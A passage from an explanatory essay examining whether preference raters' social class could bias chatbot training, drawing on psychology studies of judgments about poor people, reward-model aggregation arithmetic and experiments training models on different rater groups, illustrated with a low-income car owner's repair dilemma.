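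The researchers then classified 44 inconsistent cases from PRISM in which the prompt and answer were exactly the same:

- In 25 cases, they judged that the rater had no real opinion, as with the greeting.
- In 14, the rater seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot. A neutral answer about whether Kanye was a good role model received 87 from one rater and later 54 from the same person, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.
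- In four, the rater seemed confused or careless.
- Only one looked like a real preference that had not yet settled.

These classifications depend on the researchers' own reading of each case, but they suggest one way class could affect ratings. A rater who has asked an employer for a wage advance may already have a firm view of answer B, while one who has never needed an advance may form an opinion on the spot.

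In PluriHarms, neither education nor income predicted how inconsistent a rater was. Inconsistency is therefore unlikely to explain a gap between education groups, and would more often make one look smaller. If a third of the choices in the Bangalore study had been made by coin toss, a true gap of 36 percentage points would have appeared as 24.

The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters did differ in another way, giving harm scores about 13 points lower on average. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. But in their appendix, the verdict reverses on 17 of the 150 requests (11%) when only the more consistent half votes, and on 11 (7%) when only the less consistent half does. Together, these roughly equal the reported 18.6%. The measure of inconsistency is also debatable, because it compares a rater's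 scores for different requests on the same theme. A careful rater who sees large differences between two requests about privacy could count as inconsistent.

Raters can also be consistent in their choices but interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. If well-off raters usually took it to mean informative and poorer raters usually took it to mean practical, they could choose different car-repair answers even if they agreed about what each answer would do for the car owner. Repeating the question wouldn't reveal this, but asking raters to explain their choices might.

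Some differences in ratings could reflect how well people read the answers rather than what they prefer. In another POPQUORN task, people with graduate degrees did slightly better than those with a high-school education at finding the answer to a question in a passage. Chatbot answers can be long, and if a rater misses the sentence about interest-free credit, their rating doesn't reflect their view of it.

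### When the job changes the rating

Working conditions could produce a gap that looks like a class difference. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that people under sustained stress may come to prefer answers that offer immediate sympathy and reassurance, and they propose an audit to test whether strain changes raters' choices. The stress might come from distressing conversations in the rating work itself, or from content moderation that the same workers do at other times. Most evidence of strain comes from moderation and safety labeling, with little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot answers.

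In one illustration, raters make 20% of their choices under strain, and strain raises the probability of choosing the reassuring answer by 15 percentage points. The overall probability of choosing that answer then rises by 3 points, and adding more raters under the same conditions does not change this.

Shared conditions also make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. If raters fall into groups of n and their judgments have a correlation of ρ within each group, the effective sample size is the number of raters divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the data would be about as informative as the choices of 48 independent people. Nobody has measured this correlation among preference raters, so the 48 is only an illustration.

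If a dataset identifies its raters, auditors would check whether each rater's choices change during a session, after a run of disturbing material, or when an employer changes the rules. If it doesn't, they would use indirect signs, such as timestamps and the share of sensitive prompts in a batch. Outsiders could also test whether public chat models answer people in distress in the predicted reassuring style. But only developers' data on individual raters could show whether the preference for reassurance grows with exposure to disturbing material.

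Low-paid raters may differ from well-paid ones in both class background and working conditions. If a rater earning $15 an hour has five minutes per task and a lawyer earning $150 an hour has twenty, they could choose differently even if they had similar class backgrounds. To compare them fairly, researchers would need to give both the same pay, instructions and time. If their choices then became more alike, working conditions would explain at least part of the original gap.

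## Why might people misjudge what is reasonable for someone poorer?

Raters could misjudge the car owner's situation in three ways. They might not know about a constraint, and assume, for example, that she has a credit card. They might know she has no card but misjudge a need, because they think someone in her position is used to setbacks or can manage without a car. Or they might apply a stricter moral standard. A rater who knows that she has no card and can't get to work without the car may still feel that she should have saved, and like an answer that tells her this. The same rater might find that remark out of place in an answer to a lawyer waiting for a late payment.

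Telling the rater that she has no card would correct that factual mistake, but it might not change the rater's view of what she needs or deserves. Psychologists have studied such judgments by asking people about a stranger's feelings, purchases or failures. None of the experiments below asked people to compare chatbot answers, so applying the results to raters is an inference.

### Does hardship toughen people?

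Cheek and Shafir (2020), in *The thick skin bias in judgments about people in poverty*, showed people a photograph and a short description of someone named Jordan, who grew up in a large American city. Some participants read that Jordan's parents struggled to find steady work and that the family often lacked money for food or rent. Others read that the parents had well-paid jobs and the family never struggled. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 10, how badly Jordan would take 11 unpleasant events, such as a badly cooked takeout meal, an insult from the boss, or a heating breakdown in midwinter.

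Participants thought the poorer Jordan would suffer less. In the first four studies the gap was more than one standard deviation, whether the photograph showed a white, Black, Asian or Latino person. Another study added a Jordan whose finances were not described. That Jordan scored 6.97, almost exactly halfway between the poorer one (6.03) and the richer one (7.90), so people seem to believe both that poverty makes someone tougher and that a comfortable life makes someone less tough.

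Most of the 18 studies used online volunteers, but the last used a nationally representative American panel. Cheek and Shafir recruited 1,074 adults, dropped those who failed an attention check, and analyzed the answers of 771. People expect five of the ten events to happen more often to poor people. For these, ratings averaged 7.03 for the poorer person and 7.73 for the richer one, a gap of 0.39 standard deviations. For the other five, which people consider equally unexpected for rich and poor, the averages were 5.94 and 6.90, a gap of 0.49 standard deviations. If you picked one rating of a poorer person and one of a richer person at random, the richer person's would be higher about 61% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

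These gaps are less than half the size of those in the first four studies. They may also be slightly inaccurate, because more than a quarter of the panel members failed the attention check and were excluded, and weighting the rest to match the population can't fully correct for that.

Cheek and Shafir also tested other explanations. Participants thought a compliment from the boss or a trip to the beach would please the poorer Jordan more, which suggests they did not see poor people as having weaker feelings in general. The gap was also large for events equally unexpected for rich and poor people, such as nearly being hit by a speeding car, so participants did not seem to reason that poor people suffer less because they see trouble coming. Someone from a well-off family seemed much tougher to them after a single year of poverty. They even thought that being ignored by a classmate would bother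 a poor five-year-old less than a rich one.

The evidence suggests this belief is wrong. Cheek and Shafir cite research showing that brief, controllable adversity can make people more resilient, while the repeated and often uncontrollable hardship of poverty tends to make later troubles worse. Their own participants also rated how the events would affect themselves. Those with lower SES didn't expect to suffer less than others did, and in the national sample they expected to suffer more. These comparisons are imperfect, because two people may rate the same distress differently. But several of the events are clearly worse for poor people. For example, when the heating fails, a family with savings can go to a hotel, which a poor family may not be able to afford.

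The belief is also common among people whose work should have corrected it. The gap was 0.93 standard deviations among 89 social workers and social-work students, and 1.39 among 37 trainee therapists. Teachers showed smaller gaps. Hiring experts as raters therefore might not remove the bias.

The car owner told the model that she will lose her job without the car, which makes it harder for a rater to underestimate the harm. If she had written only that her car had broken down and she had $140, a rater with this bias might accept advice to leave the repair until after payday. Cheek expected the bias to disappear for serious events, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly, but it was just as strong for them as for minor ones.

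### A television, a car seat and a safe street

Hagerty and Barasz (2020), in *Inequality in socially permissible consumption*, studied what people think it is acceptable for others to buy. They ran eleven preregistered studies with about 4,000 American participants in total.

In one study, a man named Joe won a $200 Target gift card in a raffle and spent it on a television. Participants who read that he had a low-paying job were less likely to call the purchase responsible, or to agree that he deserved it, than those who read that he had a high-paying job. They were also harsher than participants who knew nothing about his income, as Warren (2020) reports in *Why are we so quick to scrutinise how low-income families spend their money?* In another study, a mother chose the more expensive of two car seats with similar safety scores. Participants who thought she had a low income considered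 her choice less acceptable and less necessary.

MinnPost's *Why Americans are harsh in judging purchases made by low income people* (2020) describes a study in which participants judged 19 of 20 categories of goods and services, including mobile phones, rugs and pet products, less acceptable for a poorer buyer. The only exception was personal care products such as shampoo and toothpaste.

Ordinary budgeting might explain some of this. A poorer person has to give up more to buy a television, so a participant could reasonably call it a less responsible purchase without thinking any worse of Joe. Budgeting is a weaker explanation for judgments about whether he deserved it, particularly since he paid with a prize.

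It also fits poorly with a study about housing. Participants rated how necessary 20 features of a home were for a family of four, and rated 17 of them less necessary when the family had a low income. These included a safe neighborhood and being close to a hospital or doctor. Some participants may have taken "necessary" to mean "realistic on this budget", but any who took it literally thought that poor families need safety less.

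Hagerty and Barasz argue that people find a purchase less acceptable for a poorer buyer because they think the buyer needs it less. To see whether this affects what people give, they offered participants a choice between giving someone a $100 card for the grocery chain Trader Joe's and a $200 card for the electronics chain Best Buy. A quarter chose the electronics card for a low-income recipient, compared with more than half for a high-income one, so participants gave the poorer recipient less money on average.

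The poorer recipients weren't necessarily worse off with the grocery card. A $100 grocery card saves a household $100 it would have spent on food anyway, while a $200 electronics card is worth $200 only to someone who wants electronics. A participant who chose groceries might have correctly guessed what a poor family would prefer. The experiment shows that people choose differently for rich and poor recipients, but it doesn't show that they choose badly for the poor ones.

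A rater might mistakenly think that a consultant who visits clients needs a car but a warehouse worker doesn't, and so prefer the advice that the worker sell her car and take the bus. If her shift starts at 5 a.m. and the first bus leaves at 6, she could not follow that advice and keep her job.

A stricter moral standard could show in smaller details. Suppose she had mentioned a $15-a-month streaming subscription. Canceling it would cover about 3% of the $460 she is short, so an answer that opened with this suggestion would reproach her more than it would help. A rater who would mark down that opening for a richer user but not for her is holding her to a stricter standard. If the rater thinks canceling would solve most of the problem, they have made an arithmetic mistake.

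### What calm people get wrong

Even raters who think no less of poor people may find it hard to imagine having $140 to last nine days. George Loewenstein first described the hot-cold empathy gap in 1996. People in a calm or "cold" state underestimate how much a "hot" state such as hunger, fear, pain or craving would change what they want and do. People in a hot state can wrongly expect their present wants to last.

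Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) argue in *Changing Places* that people predict someone else's reaction by first imagining how they themselves would react in that situation, then adjusting for how different the other person seems. If they misjudge their own reaction, they adjust from a mistaken estimate, and the error carries into their prediction about the other person.

They tested this at a university gym. Some people answered questions just before exercising and others just afterwards, when they were hotter and thirstier. All read about three hikers lost without food or water. Before exercise, 57% thought that thirst would bother the hikers more than hunger, compared with 88% after exercise. When asked about themselves in the hikers' place, 61% thought thirst would bother them more before exercise, compared with 92% after. In the statistical analysis, thirst affected people's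 predictions about the hikers only through their predictions about themselves.

OpenAI told its InstructGPT raters to settle borderline cases by asking which answer they would rather receive. This relies on the same kind of imagination. A rater who feels calm while working may picture herself calmly comparing credit cards, but if she were nine days from payday and at risk of losing her job, she might want someone to tell her whom to call first.

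The gap could also lead raters to score answer B too highly. Much of its advice involves asking for favors, such as a lift from a coworker or an advance from an employer. In another experiment, Van Boven and colleagues asked people to predict whether someone else would dance to the song "Super Freak" in front of a large audience for $5. People who only imagined facing the choice themselves expected others to be more willing than did people who really faced it. The calmer group underestimated how much embarrassment affects the decision. A rater who has never had to ask a boss for money might likewise think it easier than it is.

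These findings describe a gap between states that the same person moves in and out of, not between classes. A rater on a low wage may feel calm the day after payday, while a lawyer whose card was declined this morning may be close to panic. Poorer raters probably panic about money more often, and might find that panic easier to imagine, but experiments on thirst and embarrassment don't test that.

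Class might matter to the second step, in which people adjust for how different the other person seems. Van Boven and colleagues describe a study by O'Brien and Ellsworth in which people answered questions about a lost hiker either indoors or outside in a Michigan winter. Those outside were more likely to think the cold would trouble the hiker, but only if the hiker shared their politics. If class works the same way, a well-off rater may not imagine being in the car owner's place at all. The rater might then rely on general beliefs about poor people, including that they are tough.

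### Shortsighted, or short of options?

Raters may also believe that being short of money makes people shortsighted. They could then see answer B as indulging the car owner's focus on this week and answer A as a useful correction. Much of the well-known research that seemed to support this belief has since held up poorly.

Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir proposed in 2012 that scarcity creates its own mindset, in which the shortage takes up mental capacity and draws attention away from everything else. This narrowing of attention is called tunneling. Someone who urgently needs cash might therefore overlook the interest rate on a loan. According to *From financial scarcity to risk and time preferences*, the theory also predicts that reduced mental capacity makes people more averse to risk and less patient about money.

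A main piece of evidence for tunneling came from a game in which players fired blueberries at targets. "Rich" players had 15 shots on each level and "poor" players had three. The poor players took longer to aim and scored more points per shot, 2.31 compared with 1.67. Some players could borrow shots from later levels, losing two later shots for each one borrowed. Poor players borrowed 24% of their budget and rich players 2%, and the option to borrow lowered the poor players' scores. Shah and colleagues concluded that scarcity had made people focus on the current shot and neglect the later shots they would lose by borrowing.

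tho Pesch, Langenhoff and Srinivasan (2026), in *Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity*, found a simpler explanation in the same data. On the first three shots of each level, rich and poor players scored about equally. The rich players' average was lower because they kept firing after most of the targets had gone. Poor players borrowed more because they ran out of shots with targets still standing on 45% of levels, compared with 2% for rich players. When players did face the choice, the poor borrowed 69% of the time and the rich every time, although the rich faced it too rarely for a firm comparison.

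The three researchers then ran a new version in which everyone could buy insurance equally often. Poor and rich players bought about the same number of the eight good-value policies, and poor players bought fewer of the two bad-value ones. A second experiment from 2012 that had been central to the theory has failed to replicate.

The evidence that money worries reduce mental capacity is also mixed. In an influential study by Mani and colleagues, thinking about expensive hypothetical problems lowered test scores for people with lower incomes but not for people with higher incomes. *Do scarcity-related cues affect the sustained attentional performance of the poor* (Szecsi, Bognar and Szaszi, 2025) summarizes a review of 13 such experiments. The average effect was 0.07 standard deviations, with a margin of error that includes zero, and results varied widely.

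They then ran a much larger test with 4,280 people in Hungary. Some participants wrote down what came to mind when they saw phrases such as "unpaid bills" or "original Rolex", and others did the same for neutral phrases. Everyone then did an attention task. The money phrases didn't affect poorer participants differently from richer ones. However, the phrases prompted thoughts about scarcity without making people worry, so the result may not apply to someone who is about to lose her job.

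*Scarcity, cognition, and health decision-making* describes a field experiment in two Chinese provinces. In Yunnan, villagers prompted to think about urgent financial needs solved 54.6% of a set of reasoning puzzles, while the comparison group solved 61.5%. In Shaanxi, the same prompt made no meaningful difference. Income didn't significantly change the effect in either province.

Money worries may impair thinking in some settings, but the evidence is too uneven to assume that a poor user is reasoning badly or that a poor rater will judge answers badly. Tho Pesch and colleagues suggest that people short of money often face a different task from people with plenty. A diner on a tight budget has to add up menu prices that a richer diner can ignore. The car owner may be thinking about this week because $140 won't last until payday, and someone with better habits but the same $140 would have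 to do the same.

A rater who sees only one of the car owner's constraints may misjudge her options and think her need for help is exaggerated. *The Ironies of Poverty Contexts*, a set of slides on Shafir's research published by IFS, quotes the philosopher Marilyn Frye's comparison with a birdcage, in which anyone who looks closely at a single wire can't see why the bird doesn't fly around it. Each of the car owner's constraints can also look avoidable on its own. She has no credit card, but she could ask for a lift. Her coworkers live across town, but she could take the bus. The bus leaves too late, but she could change her shift.

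### From a stranger's feelings to a pair of answers

The people in these experiments have much in common with raters. Cheek and Shafir recruited many participants through Mechanical Turk, which also supplied part of Anthropic's early rater pool. But choosing between two answers, as raters do, is a different task from rating how upset Jordan would be, so a bias in one may not appear in the other.

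A rater's bias may cancel out when they compare two answers. Suppose a rater thinks the car owner's distress is a 6 when it is really an 8, and so slightly undervalues both answers. If the rater undervalues them by the same amount, the preference between them doesn't change, and a reward model trained on such preferences would not learn the bias. The mistake matters only when the answers differ in how seriously they take her problem, for example if one deals with this week and the other with next year.

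Raters also have to know, or guess, that the user is poor. Hagerty and Barasz's participants read about a buyer's income, but someone who asks a chatbot how to fix a car may not mention money. In that case, the more likely mistake is about the user's constraints, because raters may assume that the user's finances are like their own. The car owner does state her balance, which makes this mistake less likely but gives raters a reason to apply their beliefs about poor people.

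Finally, participants in most of these experiments had only a short description and their own beliefs to go on, while raters often also have a rubric. Raters' views about what the user deserves may have little influence if they have to check whether she could carry out the advice within nine days, but could matter more if they only have to choose the more helpful answer. The experiments therefore give reasons to look for a class bias in ratings, but they don't provide an estimate of how many choices it would change.

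### Would poorer raters judge better?

Some research suggests that poorer people are better at recognizing others' emotions. *Social Class, Contextualism, and Empathic Accuracy* (Kraus, Côté and Keltner, 2010) reported three studies in which people of lower social class scored higher on a test of empathic accuracy, judged an interaction partner's feelings more accurately, and were better at reading emotions from pictures of eyes. One of the experiments used university employees, with education as a stand-in for class, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Upper-Class People Have Trouble Recognizing Others' Emotions*. In the study with the pictures, the researchers tried to change how high participants felt on the social ladder by asking them to compare themselves with someone at the very top or bottom.

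Researchers disagree about how general the result is. Some describe the link as modest but reliable. *How generalizable is the inverse relationship between social class and emotion perception?* reused the ladder exercise and concluded that the link comes with "important caveats". It recommends studying which measures of class predict which skills, and in which populations. Even if the finding is correct, it may not matter much for rating chatbot answers, because raters don't see the car owner's eyes and can't learn whether a garage accepts instalments by recognizing fear in a face.

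The research on thick skin gives less reason for optimism, because Cheek and Shafir found no consistent relation between participants' SES and the strength of their bias. Participants with low SES thought that hardship had toughened other poor people but not themselves. Cheek and Shafir suggest that this belief may ease the discomfort of people who live well while others struggle, and may help people who have struggled find some meaning in their hardship.

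The wording of the task could therefore affect which answer poorer raters choose. They may draw on an accurate sense of how bad such a week is when choosing the answer they would want for themselves, but assume that "this user" can cope with it when choosing the answer that is best for her. Cheek and Shafir didn't test this with chatbot answers, but it follows from the difference between how their participants judged themselves and others.

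Having overcome a hardship may also make people less sympathetic. In *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care*, Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren (2015) surveyed 54 participants in a charity-style "polar plunge", where people jump into icy water in March. They asked about a man who had wanted to take part but gave up because of the cold. Those who answered before their own plunge rated their compassion for him at 4.60 on a seven-point scale. Those who answered within a week afterwards rated it at 3.54 and felt more contempt.

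People who got through an ordeal find someone else's failure to do so less excusable. Ruttan and colleagues explain this partly by the empathy gap, in which people remember that the ordeal was hard but can't recall how it felt. These people also know that they got through it themselves.

They also studied unemployment, which is closer to the car owner's troubles. They asked 227 Americans about a man who couldn't find work and began selling drugs. People who had once been unemployed but now had jobs were the least compassionate.

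| Participants' experience of unemployment | Compassion for the man (1–7) | Agreement that unemployment is difficult to overcome (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed now | 5.15 | 5.48 |
| Never unemployed | 4.78 | 5.01 |
| Unemployed in the past | 4.36 | 4.60 |

The difference between the currently and formerly unemployed is clear. The difference between the formerly and never unemployed is less certain, because the main statistical test compared the formerly unemployed with the other two groups together. If the three groups were about the same size, the gap of 0.42 points in compassion between the formerly and never unemployed is about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The researchers also couldn't assign people to unemployment at random, so those who found work again may have differed from the others from the start. The polar plunge study is better evidence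 because it directly compared people who had taken the plunge with people who hadn't, and it randomly assigned when each person answered.

In a further study, people who had come through a hardship were harsher toward someone who failed to cope with it but kinder to someone who managed. Earlier research found that shared experience also increases sympathy for people still going through the same thing. The car owner hasn't failed at anything yet, so a rater who was once broke might be especially sympathetic to her. If she wrote that she had already missed a rent payment and taken out a payday loan, the same rater might prefer the answer that scolded her. Most people wouldn't expect this, since participants in the last of the five studies predicted that those who had been through a hardship would be the most forgiving.

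Koo, Piff and Shariff found a similar pattern among rich Americans. Those who had become rich thought it was easier to move up in society than those born rich did, and people who thought it was easier tended to have less sympathy for the poor. A banker from a poor family may remember weeks like the car owner's and still believe that anyone can escape them with enough effort.

Poorer raters' clearest advantage would probably be their knowledge of constraints, which these psychologists didn't test. Someone who has recently asked an employer for an advance may know how long it takes and what it costs. That knowledge is separate from empathy. Van Boven and colleagues describe a study in which new mothers felt they understood other new mothers better than pregnant women without children did, but were no more accurate about what the other mothers were thinking. Similarly, a rater who has been broke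 might know which garages take instalments without being any better at judging how the car owner feels about asking for them.

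## Does a difference between raters survive training?

Differences between raters can survive training. In the most relevant experiment, models trained on different groups' ratings behaved slightly differently, though the experiment didn't compare classes. When a mixed group of raters is used, standard training combines their choices into a single score, which usually follows the larger group. Developers also shape ratings through instructions, hiring tests and AI feedback, any of which could outweigh a rater's own view.

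### One score for a mixed pool

As an invented example, suppose that 70% of financially secure raters and 25% of insecure raters prefer answer A, the emergency fund and the credit card. In a pool that is 80% secure, A gets 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 25% = 61% of the choices. A reward model that fits those choices scores A higher than B by ln(0.61/0.39) = 0.45 points. If only 40% of the pool is secure, A's share falls to 43% and the gap becomes −0.28, so B scores higher. The two answers score equally when about 56% of the pool is secure.

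Reward models trained on each group separately would learn gaps of +0.85 and −1.10. The mixed pool gives a gap of +0.45, which makes A look slightly better for everyone even though the two groups disagree sharply.

The last step of training can exaggerate the majority's preference. If β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the chat model close to its starting point, the ideal solution to the trade-off between that penalty and high scores is:

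odds of A over B after training = odds before training × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

The table applies this formula to a chat model that starts out equally likely to write A or B, with β set at 0.1.

| Secure raters in the pool | Choices for A | Learned gap, r(A) − r(B) | How often the trained model writes A rather than B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | +0.85 | over 99% |
| 80% | 61% | +0.45 | 99% |
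| about 56% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 40% | 43% | −0.28 | 6% |
| 0% | 25% | −1.10 | under 1% |

In the pool where 80% of raters are secure, raters chose B 39% of the time, but the trained model would write B only about 1% of the time. A stronger penalty would preserve more of the minority's influence. With β at 1, the model would write B 39% of the time, matching the raters' choices. Real training also stops short of the ideal solution.

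The calculation assumes the reward model has learned how the pool splits on this question. But only a few people judge any one pair, so the reward model has to generalize from raters' choices on other questions about bills, debts and breakdowns.

Prompts can reveal some of what the training data doesn't record about raters. Lambert describes an interface, used for Anthropic's early data, in which raters talked with the model and then chose between two answers. If insecure raters write about their own money troubles, they will tend to be the ones judging answers to prompts that mention an almost empty bank account. The reward model can then learn to score B higher for those prompts, even if most raters in the pool are secure. It can't learn this if all raters judge the same prompts, written by other people. Lambert lists as an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also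 judge the answers, because people may reward a model for agreeing with them.

### Counting choices, not stakes

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects ratings but isn't part of the reward model's input. Its main example is income. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. This is slightly more convenient for most customers but seriously harms students who need the grant to afford college.

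In an invented example, leaving out the grant is worth 1 point to each of the 80% of customers with high incomes, and including it is worth 20 points to each of the other 20%. Including it is better by 3.2 points per customer on average. But training counts each choice equally, however much depends on it. Because 80% of choices favor leaving the grant out, the reward model scores the omission 1.39 points higher. The scores would be the same if including the grant were worth 2,000 points to each of the poorer customers.

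With more than two possible answers, the result also depends on what the other answers are. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this kind of training makes the reward model rank answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the probability that raters prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

Suppose the car owner's chatbot also produces answer C, which recommends a payday loan, and the 60% of raters who are secure rank the answers A, B, C. The 40% who are insecure rank them B, C, A, placing C above A because the loan would at least get the car repaired this week.

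| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: emergency fund and credit card | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B: ways to get through this week | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C: payday loan | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model scores B about 0.3 points above A, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. B, the insecure minority's choice, scores higher because all raters prefer it to C, the loan, while only the secure raters prefer A to C. If the chatbot had never produced C, A would have scored higher than B. The effect of a class difference therefore depends partly on which other answers the model wrote during data collection.

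Borda counts can also reward dishonest ratings. If the secure raters pretended to prefer the payday loan to B, A would rank first. A paid rater would rarely have a reason to do this, but customers who give feedback on a product they use might.

The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of answers is compared equally often, and that the reward model is flexible enough to give any answer any score. In practice, none of these conditions holds exactly.

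Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, the reward model still ranks answers by their average value to people. Ordinary carelessness might come close to meeting that condition. Class probably wouldn't, because a rater's finances could change their view of answers that assume a credit card but not of other answers. In general, no method can recover average value from choices alone, however many there are, because a choice doesn't record how much it mattered to the rater. Giving more weight to strong preferences isn't always safe either because, as the researchers point out, catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

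They also built a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They tested it on Anthropic data in which raters had judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The text accounted for 89% of the variation in estimated scores with one set alone and 77% with the other, but only 53% with both sets together and no label to tell them apart. A developer could use this method to find questions on which raters split, even without records of who the raters were, but it wouldn't show whether the split came from income.

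### Models trained on different groups

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether differences between groups of raters carry over into trained models. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, and each person rated five answers on five qualities, including toxicity, helpfulness and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. All the prompts were about gender, and the answers came from a small model without safety training. The researchers recorded age, gender, country, ethnicity and politics, but not income, education or occupation, so the study did not test class.

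Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving an answer a higher toxicity rating. The odds of a higher rating for emotional awareness were 44% higher among Black participants than among white ones, and 27% higher among conservatives than among liberals. These figures are differences in odds, although the study's abstract describes them as percentage differences in the ratings themselves. The analysis allowed for some raters being stricter than others, which the original analysis of email politeness in POPQUORN did not.

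Ali and colleagues then used direct preference optimization to train separate versions of seven small open models on equal numbers of ratings from each group. GPT-4o-mini scored their answers. Models trained on women's ratings were 3.4 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 points higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 4.7 points higher than those trained on Black participants'.

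The last two results are surprising because conservative and Black participants had found *more* emotional awareness in the answers, but the models trained on their ratings showed less of it. One possible explanation is that generous raters reject fewer answers and so teach a model less about what to avoid. If poorer raters were easier to satisfy with financial advice, a model trained on their ratings could give worse advice for the same reason. Another possibility is that GPT-4o-mini's scores reflect a standard of emotional awareness closer to that of the liberal and white raters. Its scores matched those of two human experts 85% of the time on 50 answers, but the experts may have used the same standard.

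These differences also come from comparing models trained entirely on one group or the other. Real pools are mixed, so changes in their makeup would probably have smaller effects. If the effect were proportional to a group's share, cutting that share from 80% to 40%, as in the car-repair example, would change the scores by 1.4 to 2 points.

How Ali and colleagues handled disagreement between raters made a bigger difference. About three people rated each answer, and they disagreed roughly 85% of the time. The researchers compared five ways of turning the toxicity ratings into training data.

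| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity (scale from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Keep one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | −0.039 |

Training on every rating instead of only the majority's reduced toxicity by a further 0.084, more than twice the difference between models trained on women's and men's ratings. Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.044 more than training on the same ratings converted to agree or disagree, which is also larger than the gender difference.

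The result for unanimous answers is hard to interpret, because keeping only those answers discarded most of the data as well as the dissent. The difference between averaging and majority voting is more informative, since both produce one rating per answer. It suggests that minority ratings contained useful information. But the researchers measured how toxic the models were, not whether the models' answers reflected the minority's views.

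In the pool that is 80% secure, if three randomly chosen raters judge each pair of car-repair answers and the developer keeps the majority's choice, A's share rises from 61% to 66%. With 101 raters per pair, it would be about 99%. If the developer keeps only unanimous choices by three raters, 71% of the pairs drop out, and 79% of the rest favor A. Discarding disagreement, which may look like removing errors, also removes more of the smaller group's choices.

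### Instructions can replace a rater's taste

According to Lambert, developers and data companies agree on detailed instructions for raters, which set priorities and cover unusual cases. These instructions could narrow a class difference. For example, they might say to prefer "financially responsible" advice, and most raters might take this to mean saving and avoiding debts to friends or employers. Secure raters might then choose A 65% of the time and insecure raters 60%. A pool with 80% secure raters would choose A 64% of the time, and a pool with 40% would choose it 62% of the time, so the mix of raters would hardly affect the result.

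That would almost eliminate the class difference among raters, but A would win in both pools because of the author's wording. If the author had written "advice the user can act on before payday", B might have won in both. The result would now reflect the author's perspective, which a survey of the raters' incomes would not detect.

In *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lodoen and Orchard (2025) warn that unclear instructions can bias ratings systematically. They also cite research by Parmar and colleagues on "instruction bias", in which people who produce data pick up patterns from the instructions. One worked example about an emergency fund in the instructions could therefore influence thousands of choices.

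Lambert lists as an open question whether professional crowdworkers "follow the instructions or their innate values". A vague instruction to prefer "helpful" answers leaves more room for those values than one to reject answers with false statements.

### Hiring people who agree

Developers can also reduce disagreement by choosing raters who are likely to agree. When OpenAI screened raters for InstructGPT, it compared candidates' rankings with those of its own researchers. Lodoen and Orchard report that Anthropic selected people who wrote well, hoping they would also judge answers better. They also report that another team relied on a "super group" whose judgments closely matched those of experts.

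A hypothetical test shows how this could change a pool of raters. Half of the applicants are financially secure and half are not, and they pass only if they choose A, the researchers' favorite. Using the earlier percentages, 70% of the secure applicants and 25% of the insecure ones pass, so the new pool is 74% secure. Its insecure members are also unusual, because all of them chose A. Recruiting more people through the same test would add insecure raters, but none who prefer B.

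Real tests are much less severe. A candidate who needs about 75% agreement across many questions can disagree about car repairs and still pass. If the questions mostly concern factual errors or offensive language, screening might remove few people with unusual views about money. Writing tests could have a stronger effect on the class makeup of the rater pool, since people with more schooling would probably do better on them, whatever their views on emergency funds.

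Screening therefore brings raters closer to the views of the researchers who set the test, so it doesn't remove a class perspective when those researchers have one themselves. This is an advantage in mathematics, where the researchers can check their answers, but the car-repair pair has no answer key, so the test would treat the researchers' opinion as the correct answer.

### When a model does the judging

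AI feedback can remove individual human choices from the process, and it is much cheaper. According to Lambert, one piece of human preference data costs about a dollar or more, while a judgment from a frontier model costs less than a cent.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has a lot of noise but little bias, while AI feedback has little noise but a lot of bias. This seems too favorable to human data where class matters, because a pool of mostly secure raters can lean consistently toward A, and collecting more choices from that pool won't correct the lean.

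The description of AI feedback fits the car-repair example better. Suppose the judge is a model trained on the choices of the pool that is 80% secure, and it always picks the answer it scores higher. It would choose A every time, although A got only 61% of the original choices. The judgments used to train a new model would then reflect the secure majority's preference and contain no sign of the class difference or that anyone had preferred B.

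Developers can instead give the judge written principles. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model picks whichever of two answers better fits a principle from a list that people wrote. Lambert gives examples of principles about whether an answer encourages violence or is truthful. Both car-repair answers could satisfy those principles, so the judge would have to choose between them on other grounds, which it might have learned from earlier human ratings or from the text it was trained on before that. A principle about whether advice suits the user's budget would give it more guidance, but someone would have to think of writing one.

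Anthropic has experimented with training models on principles that outside groups created. Poorer people could influence models this way without working as raters, but only if the groups include them and the principles cover questions that matter to them.

Some research favors sending difficult comparisons to human raters and using AI feedback for the rest. Raters would then make a smaller share of all judgments, but if they saw mainly the questions that models answer with low confidence, they could still decide contested ones such as the car-repair pair.

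### OpenAI's published rules

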